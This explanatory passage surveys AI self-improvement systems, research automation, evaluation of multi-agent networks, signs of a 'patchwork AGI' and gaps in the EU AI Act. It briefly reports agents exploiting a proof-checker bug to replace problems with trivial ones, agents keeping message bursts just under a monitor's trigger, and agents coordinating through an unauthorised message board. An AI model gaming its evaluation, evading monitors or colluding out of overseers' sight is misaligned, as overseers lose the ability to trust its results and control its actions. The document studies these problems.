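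The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own scaffold, whereas AlphaEvolve mostly rewrites solutions to other problems. AlphaEvolve has an option that lets its language model revise the instructions in its own prompts, which makes a small part of the improvement procedure $P$ editable, but the rest of $P$ stays as its designers wrote it.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computation in neural networks. The school method for two 4×4 matrices uses 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs 49 when applied twice. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 if the entries may be complex numbers. It found this method by improving a standard search program over 15 rounds of edits, scoring each version by how few multiplications its methods needed.

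Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in about 20 per cent. For many of these problems it evolved search heuristics, each of which had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best solution so far. Early heuristics made large gains from a random start, while later ones specialised in fine adjustments.

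This is close to what Lenat wanted from EURISKO, except that an automatic score replaces his morning reviews. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the need for an automatic score rules out problems that require manual experiments.

### What AlphaEvolve gained at Google

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement of the system, lists these gains in Google's own computing:

- A new heuristic for Borg, the program that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources on average.
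- A kernel (a low-level program for one basic operation) that multiplies matrices in Gemini became 23 per cent faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.
- A version of FlashAttention, a kernel for another common operation in language models, became up to 32.5 per cent faster.
- A circuit in a coming TPU lost some unnecessary bits, although the announcement gives no figure for the saving.

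Making the matrix kernel much faster shortened training only slightly because the kernel is a small part of the work. If 23 per cent faster means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel took up about 5 per cent of training time, which is the most that even an infinitely fast kernel could have saved.

One per cent is also small compared with the normal pace of progress. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use in their estimates, the field gains 1 per cent about every three days. AlphaEvolve would have to find about 110 such improvements a year to match that pace on its own. That is conceivable, because Genewein and colleagues attribute most past efficiency gains to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. A system that found small improvements quickly and cheaply could contribute a great deal.

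AlphaEvolve forms a feedback loop, since it shortened the training of the models it runs on, but the loop is weak. If training 1 per cent faster made the next round of improvements 1 per cent larger, a second gain of 1 per cent would become only 1.01 per cent. The time AlphaEvolve saves engineers may matter more. Google DeepMind says that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work, which frees experts for the stages of research that AlphaEvolve can't do.

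Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports further gains a year later. Google's engineers now use the system regularly in TPU design. In two days it found better rules for what a computer should keep in fast memory, work that had taken people months. It also cut by 20 per cent the extra data that Spanner, Google's large database, writes to storage.

Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The gain was far larger than the 1 per cent for Gemini, probably because specialists had already spent years tuning Google's code. All these figures come from Google or its customers. Anant Nawalgaria of Google reports that AlphaEvolve became generally available to the company's cloud customers in July 2026, so more outside evidence may follow.

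### What evolutionary coding systems discover

Researchers outside Google have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve on 5 of 9 benchmarks. The comparison uses AlphaEvolve's published scores rather than a new run with equal resources.

A better score alone doesn't show whether a system has found a new idea or adjusted a few numbers. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined this in 121 runs of four open systems on mathematics and programming-contest problems, with 100 rounds per run. They used a language model to sort every edit into nine types and checked a sample of 200 edits by hand.

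Tuning, which means changing numerical settings in a program, was the most common type of edit. Edits that changed a program's structure, made it more efficient or brought in outside code were more likely to raise the score, but the systems made them less often. About 30 per cent of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The best program in a typical run was four to six edits away from the starting one, so most of the 100 rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to it.

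Some of the gains on the contest problems were also illusory. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the improved programs on private tests that the systems had not seen, and two of the four systems did worse on at least 30 per cent of the problems they attempted, even though their public scores had risen. On one problem, a system lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests while another gained 1,606.

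AlphaEvolve was not among the four systems, and Google's engineers check its changes before putting them into production. The findings still matter for the claim that such systems could take over AI research. Tuning can produce valuable gains of a few per cent, but tuning alone would not have turned older language models into transformers. The systems also repeatedly deleted and restored the same lines, which suggests that they retain little information about what they have already tried.

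### Evolving learned optimisers

An optimiser searches for the best solution to a problem, such as the lightest bridge design that will still stand. A black-box optimiser works by trial and error, because it can measure each candidate but has no formula for how to improve it. A learned optimiser uses a neural network to adjust the search as it runs. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (September 2026), Yu, Gong and colleagues used AI agents to design such optimisers.

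The system, HADA, has two agents that run on the same general language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The task agent edits the optimiser's code. The hyper agent edits the task agent's instructions and its own, much as the meta agent does in *Hyperagents*. They start from a simple optimiser in which a small network chooses between 25 combinations of two settings. After each edit, HADA trains the new optimiser and scores it by

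$$\frac{f_0 - f_T}{f_0 - f^*}$$

where $f_0$ is the value at the start of the search, $f_T$ the best value found and $f^*$ the best possible value. A perfect optimiser scores 1.

After 100 rounds, HADA's best optimiser averaged 0.967 on 16 test functions. The starting optimiser scored 0.883, and GLEET, the best existing human-designed optimiser, scored 0.894. HADA therefore closed more than two thirds of the gap between GLEET and a perfect score.

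Yu and colleagues describe the improvement over GLEET as 121.7 per cent, which is misleading because they measure it from the score of the worst existing optimiser, 0.834. HADA's optimiser scored 0.133 above that and GLEET scored 0.060 above it, so HADA's margin is about 2.2 times GLEET's. The score of HADA's optimiser is about 8 per cent higher than GLEET's.

The starting instructions also contained a good deal of human research. They listed several established algorithms to try and made replacing the algorithm the hyper agent's top priority, because earlier versions had made small adjustments for more than 20 rounds without progress. In round 4, the task agent adopted a variant of one of the listed algorithms, and the score rose from 0.877 to 0.920.

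The most interesting change came in round 63, when the hyper agent rewrote its own instructions to check whether past edits contained new designs, and then told the task agent to combine different optimisers with local search. The score rose from 0.918 to 0.971. A better improvement procedure appears to have produced a better optimiser, but one sequence of events can't establish the cause. HADA also appears to have used its test functions to score versions during the search, which would give it an advantage in the final comparison. However, the optimiser also did well on other problems, including route planning for drones.

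Language models are trained with a different kind of optimiser from HADA's, one that calculates which way to adjust the model's parameters. HADA's optimisers could help tune settings in AI development, but a better score on these test functions does not yet contribute to the loop of AI research.

### The bottleneck arithmetic

Amdahl's law, which gives the maximum speedup for a team of agents, also applies to the stages of research. If 80 per cent of the work becomes ten times faster and the rest stays the same, a project that took 100 days takes 28, with 8 days for the faster part and 20 for the rest. The whole project is then about 3.6 times faster. Even if the automated part took no time, the other 20 days would remain, so the speedup could not exceed five.

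| Share of the work that speeds up | That part ten times faster | That part instant |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The unchanged part soon takes up most of the time. In the 80 per cent case, its share rises from 20 per cent to about 71 per cent, and further speeding up the automated part saves less and less time. Automating another stage then becomes far more valuable than improving a stage that AI already does.

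Faster coding could also shorten or lengthen the rest of the work, which this calculation assumes stays the same. Researchers can settle a disagreement with a quick experiment instead of a long discussion, but they also have more code and results to check. If the extra checking made the other 20 days of work take 30, the speedup would fall from 3.6 to 2.6. Amdahl's law describes only a single gain in speed. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in the growth model that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI.

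### How far the loop has closed

This calculation should not treat the share of Anthropic's code written by Claude, over 80 per cent in May 2026, as Claude's share of the work, because some of the hardest decisions in research produce very little code. Chen and colleagues, who cite the figure, note that in Anthropic's own account, the bottleneck is choosing which problems matter.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". It reported a share of 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company also said it had found no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI.

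The two findings are compatible. If the 26 per cent were a share of working time and that work became instant, the whole would be only about 1.4 times faster. Doubling the overall speed would require speeding up at least half of the work. Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so its total effect could be larger than this. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months matters more than the level, because the remaining share limits the speedup.

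OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. According to the news site Help Net Security, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

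Both laboratories are measuring their own progress, with definitions they chose and data that outsiders can't check. They also have an incentive to report rapid progress, because it attracts investors and customers. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders know about self-improvement inside the leading laboratories only from what those laboratories publish, so the most advanced work is also the hardest to assess.

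In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

Two cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, and authors may favour their own way of answering a question. But the result fits the laboratories' accounts. The agents could build and run the experiments but had difficulty turning them into research that an expert would accept. The bottleneck arithmetic implies that this failure limits the whole process even if the engineering takes no time.

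Judging a result is difficult when no automatic test can show whether it is right, and choosing a problem is harder still. Chen and colleagues separate these two difficulties. Better tests and proof checkers can help with judging results, but not with deciding what is worth testing. AlphaEvolve's users make that decision themselves. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to further problems in mathematics, notes that the user typically provides the scoring program.

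Writing a good score for AlphaEvolve can take many months. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use the system, reports that they spent that long discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led to valid solutions. Google DeepMind said in its announcement of AlphaEvolve that its researchers set up most of the mathematical experiments within hours, but scores are probably easier to write for mathematical problems with an exact definition than for other problems.

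### Many narrow designers or one general model

Early successes came mainly from narrow designers. Architecture search designed networks and AlphaChip laid out chips, but neither could do the other's task. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, used the same general models to propose scheduling rules, kernels, circuits and mathematical constructions. It also went further than AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system specialised in matrix multiplication, which had beaten Strassen's method for 4×4 matrices only in binary arithmetic.

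General ability seems to be a large part of the reason. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did better with better language models, whereas FunSearch had not benefited from larger ones. A developer who wants a better kernel designer may therefore do best to wait for a better general model, in line with the bitter lesson.

*Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) describes how Google used teams of agents to improve quantum algorithms for studying fusion, chemistry and enzymes. According to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026), the agents ran on the general model Gemini 4 and reduced the computing resources needed for one circuit by a factor of 11.8. Each idea had to pass Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, before it went into a shared notebook. Every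 four hours, team representatives met to compare proposals.

Errors often spread through teams of agents and weaken their work, but the proof checker prevented this by keeping invalid ideas out of the notebook, however many agents favoured them. The circuits are too large to run on today's machines, so the gains are theoretical for now. Google's researchers attribute the results to their own knowledge of quantum algorithms and their design of the teams. People again chose the problem and built the process, while a general model did the search.

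Specialised systems remain essential in these projects, but mostly as tools for evaluating results or as the results themselves. The scoring programs, chip simulators and proof checkers each do one narrow job, as do the scheduling rules and kernels that the projects produce. This partly fits Drexler's picture of services that develop services, but here a general model does the developing, whereas he argued that no research task required such breadth.

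That doesn't prove him wrong, because none of these projects compared Gemini or Claude with a model of similar size trained only for AI design. Nobody knows, then, how much of their breadth the work requires. Knowing chemistry probably helps little in designing a kernel. It might help more in choosing what to study next, a stage that none of these systems has taken over.

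## How to evaluate a system made of many systems

AlphaEvolve needs a scoring program, and agents that rewrite their own code need a set of tests, both written by people. A system that might become superintelligent needs an evaluation signal that stays informative after the system surpasses the people who designed it. Outsiders also have to decide what to test, which is harder for a network than for a single model because a network has many parts and no clear boundary.

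### The Evaluation Problem

Genewein and colleagues list the lack of a lasting evaluation signal among the main bottlenecks to superintelligence, and call it the Evaluation Problem. A self-improving system, or a large group of agents, searches hard for anything that raises its score. At best, it reaches the maximum score and gets no further guidance. At worst, it finds bugs in the test and gets better at exploiting them. Human judges are little help once the system exceeds human level, because they can't compare its answers with their own or can't check them quickly enough. Self-improvement could then stall or degenerate.

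Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a group of agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace the problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the others.

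Formal proof checkers are among the most reliable evaluators, but the conference agents still got round one. A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but someone has to make sure the statement is the right one.

Some tests can already measure ability above human level. Two chess programs can play each other, and the results show which is stronger even if no person could beat either. A program can also multiply two large prime numbers and give the product to another program to factor. The correct answer is known in advance, and the problem can be made as hard as needed. Genewein and colleagues suggest generating tests automatically in similar ways, by having systems compete and by having one system repeatedly set problems for another. But playing chess and factoring numbers are narrow skills, and nobody knows how to combine such tests into a practical test of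 general superhuman intelligence.

They also consider open-ended goals such as scientific progress, which a system probably can't pursue far without general ability. But discoveries are rare, so a system that learned whether it had improved only when it made one would get slow, noisy feedback.

### Evaluators that change with the agents

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) improves the evaluators along with the agents to keep the signal informative. It is named after the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do. The system searches a family tree of programs, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does, but each program contains both agents that do a task and evaluators that judge the results. For example, one agent writes scientific papers and another reviews them.

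An evaluator that changed all the time would make scores meaningless, because a paper that scored 7 on Monday might score 4 on Tuesday. The system therefore divides the search into periods called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator judges all the task agents.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For paper reviewers, the anchor consists of real papers and the decisions on whether to accept them.
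3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the frozen evaluator only if it does better on the anchor.
4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, and judges old programs again only when the search returns to them.

The comparison in step 3 uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, so that a few lucky answers don't decide it. For an evaluator with $S$ successes and $F$ failures, the estimate is a low percentile of the distribution $\text{Beta}(1+S, 1+F)$, which describes how accurate the evaluator might be. With the 5th percentile, an evaluator that got 9 out of 10 right scores about 0.64, while one that got 80 out of 100 right scores about 0.73 and ranks higher.

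Sampling errors can still let a worse evaluator through, but Iacob and colleagues give a limit. Let $Q$ be an evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor, and suppose that every estimate is within $\eta$ of the truth. If the evaluator with the highest estimate wins, then

$$Q(\text{new}) \ge Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta$$

With estimates accurate to 3 percentage points, a replacement could be at most 6 points worse than the evaluator it replaced.

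Deleting the old scores in step 4 also matters. When the researchers kept them, replacing the evaluator hardly changed the ranking of programs, so the new evaluator had little influence on the search.

The results are strongest in coding, where ordinary tests also help to evaluate the agents' work. The researchers compared the Red Queen system with a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine that kept its evaluators fixed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the Red Queen system's best agent solved 82.1 per cent of unseen tasks, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 75.0 per cent. Both agents used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. The two searches performed about equally well at equal cost, but only the Red Queen search kept improving after that.

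There is no automatic test for paper writing, so Iacob and colleagues asked four AI reviewers to judge the papers. The table shows the share of each writer's papers that the reviewers accepted when the two searches had cost about the same.

| AI reviewer | Writer from the fixed-evaluator search | Writer from the Red Queen search |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reviewer from Sakana AI | 1% | 2% |
| Reviewer from *Hyperagents* | 12% | 43% |
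| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 81% |
| Reviewer from the Red Queen search | 10% | 29% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% |

The Red Queen writer still does better if we exclude the reviewer from its own search (42 per cent against 26). But the reviewers disagree far more about how many papers to accept than about which writer is better. One accepts 2 per cent of the Red Queen writer's papers and another accepts 81 per cent. No human reviewed any of them, so the experiment shows that the writer got better at satisfying AI reviewers, but not whether it wrote better papers.

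The evidence is weaker in mathematics. The best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33 out of 7 on Olympiad problems, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed prover. This difference is well within the margin of error, and the Red Queen prover earned full marks less often.

### What the anchor can and cannot do

The anchor protects the system from the kind of fault seen in EURISKO, where one rule took credit for other rules' discoveries. An evaluator can't get promoted by favouring its own side, because the anchor's answers don't depend on the evaluator. The anchor also limits how far the system can improve, because past human decisions include mistakes and there is no anchor for questions beyond human ability. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the Red Queen system's improvement is still bounded, because the anchor stays fixed while the evaluators change.

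Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that an anchor may limit the quality of evaluators, and they tried to overcome this limit. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. So each time the Red Queen search replaced a reviewer, they collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The search then found a reviewer that accepted 32 per cent of the human papers and about 30 per cent of the AI-written ones, and was 80 per cent accurate on the human papers.

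This made the reviewer stricter, but not clearly better. The conference had accepted half of the human papers in the set. The reviewer accepted only 32 per cent and agreed with the conference 80 per cent of the time, so it must have rejected about 19 of every 50 papers the conference accepted, and accepted about one of every 50 the conference rejected. Equal acceptance rates suggest fairness only if the AI-written papers are as good as the human ones, which nobody checked. The extra reward pushes reviewers towards rejecting AI papers whether or not the papers deserve it.

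### A measure of general intelligence that nobody can compute

In theory there is a measure of intelligence that has no human ceiling. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2007, and both are among Genewein's co-authors. In words, an agent's intelligence is its average performance across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. In symbols,

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

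Here $\pi$ is the agent and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, each with its own rules and rewards. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight. Two environments whose shortest programs are 3 and 5 bits long have weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the first and 0.4 in the second gets $0.1 + 0.0125 = 0.1125$ from the two together.

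No computer can calculate this score exactly. The set of environments is infinite, and even a single weight can be impossible to establish. To show that a program is the shortest that produces an environment, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. Agents that approach the maximum score exist in theory, but they need impractical amounts of computing power.

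Even if we could compute the weights, an environment whose program is 100 bits longer than another's would count about $10^{30}$ times less, so designing a drug would contribute almost nothing to the score. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language. Genewein and colleagues use the measure only to explain what a test would measure as it became broader. They point to SuperARC, a benchmark that generates puzzles at different levels of program-length complexity, as a practical step in the same direction. Such a benchmark could also test abilities beyond human level.

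The formula applies to a network as well as to a single model because it depends only on actions and rewards. But an evaluator must first specify which actions belong to the network.

### Testing the whole and its parts

Suppose a company claims that its network of specialised systems can do what none of its parts can. An outside tester could check the claim with five measurements on the same tasks:

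1. Each component alone.
2. The best component, chosen on separate tasks so that luck doesn't flatter it.
3. A pooled vote, in which components answer separately and the most common answer wins, at the same cost as the whole system.
4. The whole system.
5. The whole system with each component removed in turn.

The example below uses invented numbers. A drug research system has a general language model that plans the work, a chemistry model, a statistics model and a checker that tests proposals in simulation. An evaluator gives the system 400 tasks.

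| What the tester runs | Cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| General model alone (best component) | \$0.50 | 44% |
| Chemistry model alone | \$0.20 | 21% |
| Statistics model alone | \$0.20 | 18% |
| Checker alone | \$0.10 | 0% |
| Vote over eight answers from the general model | \$4.00 | 53% |
| Whole system | \$4.00 | 61% |
| Whole without the general model | \$4.00 | 25% |
| Whole without the chemistry model | \$4.00 | 52% |
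| Whole without the statistics model | \$4.00 | 60% |
| Whole without the checker | \$4.00 | 50% |

The whole system beats its best component by 17 points. The vote shows that 9 of those points could come from making more attempts, a common result in experiments at matched compute. The other 8 come from combining the components. With 400 tasks, the margin of error on that 8-point gain is about 7 points either way, or less if the two methods tend to succeed on the same tasks, so it is probably real.

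Removing each component in turn shows where the gain comes from. The checker solves nothing alone, but the system loses 11 points without it, so testing the components separately would have missed its value. The statistics model solves 18 per cent of the tasks alone, yet removing it makes no detectable difference, presumably because the general model can do the same work. Removing the chemistry model loses 9 points, and removing the general model causes the largest loss. The company in this example has therefore built a general model with two useful specialised tools. That is weaker support for the cooperative route than a network made only of narrow systems would be.

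Several details could spoil the test. When the tester removes a component, the others should get its share of the computing budget, or part of the loss in performance will come from having less computing power. If the component is the orchestrator, something simple has to take over its job, such as a fixed rule that forwards tasks by keyword. Two components may also be able to do each other's job, so that removing either has no effect but removing both would severely harm performance. Testing every combination would find such pairs, but is impractical when there are many components.

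A vote also works only if answers can match exactly, which two essays or two molecule designs rarely do. For such tasks, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends generating separate answers, then using one more model call to read them all and write the final version. This involves the least possible communication, so a team that can't beat it with the same resources has gained nothing from its longer discussions. He also wants researchers to declare which resources they will match before they see any results, so they can't pick the comparison that favours their system.

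People can be components too. Genewein and colleagues consider defining superintelligence as a system that performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people. Under this protocol, removing the people would barely change the system's performance. Genewein and colleagues chose a lower bar, but a removal test is at least feasible, unlike a contest against ideally coordinated experts.

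### Where the system ends

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a score can depend on what counts as part of the system. This successor to the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 puts an AI system into unfamiliar games whose rules it has to discover by playing. A harness, the test's version of a scaffold, passes information between the game and the model.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, the same model got two very different scores:

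| Harness | What the model can carry forward | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to keep | 62.7% | \$26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, with long histories condensed | 99.9% | \$19,000 |

The higher score didn't come from more computing power, since that run was cheaper. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. On the games it solved in both harnesses, Astra used about half as many tokens in the adapter.

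OpenAI had noticed the effect earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with retained reasoning and condensed histories.

Both scores are correct. The standard harness gives every company's model the same kind of memory, so its score is better for comparing models. The adapter is closer to what a customer would get from OpenAI, so its score is a better guide to what the product can do. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is a mistake. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the standard harness.

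It is also unclear whether the extra 37 points should be credited to the model or the harness. The adapter adds no knowledge of the games. It preserves the model's own reasoning, and one could argue that the standard harness handicaps the model by discarding it. But a model that needs particular software to retain its reasoning doesn't have that ability by itself. Testers can avoid this dispute by publishing both scores and describing what each run included.

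Two scores are enough to evaluate one model with one harness. But a network might include search engines, databases, other companies' agents and people, and testers could count each of these as part of the system or leave it out. If a network hires a human chemist for one step, a tester who counts the chemist will get a higher score than one who doesn't. A claim that a network has reached some level therefore means little without a list of the parts that were counted.

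### Signs of a patchwork AGI

Nobody will hand testers a list of parts if general capability emerges from a network that no one designed. Tomašev and colleagues accept that such a patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival, and suggest several signs to watch for:

| Proposed sign | What an observer would need |
|---|---|
| The network routinely solves tasks in many fields that no member can solve alone | Access to every relevant member, to test it separately |
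| The best groups of agents complete harder and harder tasks | A record of which agents took part in each task |
| New collaborations produce new kinds of capability more often | An agreed way to tell a new capability from an improved one |
| Some agents form a stable core that exchanges a lot of information | Logs of messages between agents, across companies |
| Ability jumps suddenly while the group gains resources and coordinates more | Regular tests, and data on computing power and money |

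Solving tasks that no member can solve is the most important sign, because it is close to the definition of a patchwork AGI. The five measurements would detect it in a closed network with a few dozen agents. Detecting it would be harder in an open market, where agents come and go and many belong to companies that won't let outsiders test them. Whether any member can solve a task also depends on the budget, since a single agent that fails in an hour might succeed in a week.

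Success on harder tasks is easier to track, since researchers can test the best teams of systems they can assemble on public benchmarks and plot the results over time. This would measure only the teams that researchers know about, and a private network could be far ahead. New kinds of capability are the least practical sign, because they are hard to define and a large network has so many possible collaborations that most would go untested.

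The operator of a large platform could look for a stable core of agents in its own logs. But heavy traffic need not mean intelligence, because a payment system and its fraud detector would also exchange many messages. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents can copy themselves, disappear and return, or act through others, which makes it hard to tell which ones are in the core. Logs also record only the channels the operator knows about. Supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had coordinated with one another through an unauthorised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026), an investigation involving the evaluation organisation METR.

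Regular testing would reveal a sudden jump in the group's ability, but the jump could come from better individual agents rather than better cooperation. If many agents run on the same model and its developer releases a better version, they will all improve at once. Testing some of the agents alone before and after the jump would separate the two explanations. If the group's score rose sharply and theirs did not, that would suggest a change in how the agents work together.

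Agents might also learn to avoid detection. If a monitor reacts to bursts of more than 1,000 messages a minute, agents that do better without interruption may settle at 990. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the triggers to change and remain secret, as in a financial audit. That would help, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the monitor works.

A platform's operator could therefore observe most of these signs within its own network, but outsiders could observe few. The risk of missing a patchwork is greatest when it spans several companies and each operator sees only part of it.

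### Rules written for single models

Some laws are also written as if a dangerous system were a single model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which it is presumed to have if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. This count includes work that improves the model before release, such as generating training data and fine-tuning. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

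Suppose ten companies each train a specialised model with $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and the models work together. The total is $3 \times 10^{25}$, three times the threshold, but the presumption applies to each model separately, and none exceeds the threshold. The presumption also excludes the computing power used to run models, so a million copies of one model count the same as a single copy, even though teams of agents get much of their ability from what they do while running.

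Adapting existing models widens the gap. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Turning a general model into a legal or medical specialist usually takes far less. A market could therefore fill with specialists without creating many new providers under these rules.

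Under the Act, the Commission can still designate a model that falls below the threshold, based on criteria such as how autonomous the model is, what tools it can use and how many businesses use it. It could therefore designate the model behind an important orchestrator. Separate rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, apply to whole AI systems regardless of how much computing power was used to train them. But a designation applies only to a model, and the high-risk rules depend on what a system is for, so neither covers a network that has become very capable without having any particular purpose.

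Adding up the training of all the parts would be a poor remedy. If ten agents run on one model, a simple sum counts the same training ten times. Counting each model once avoids that error, but then any large directory of agents would exceed the threshold, even if the agents never worked together. A better rule would be based on what the combined system can do, measured by testing both the whole and its parts, and would hold the company that runs the orchestrator responsible.

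Such a rule applies to nobody if agents trade directly with one another without an orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues draw on company law, under which courts can hold a firm liable as a single body without working out which employee caused the harm. They also propose that every agent should have a verified identity tied to a legal owner. The comparison with a firm is limited, because a firm is registered and has assets that a court can seize, while a network formed through thousands of small transactions has neither registration nor such assets. A court would first have to establish which agents took part, which would require the same cross-company records needed to detect a patchwork AGI.
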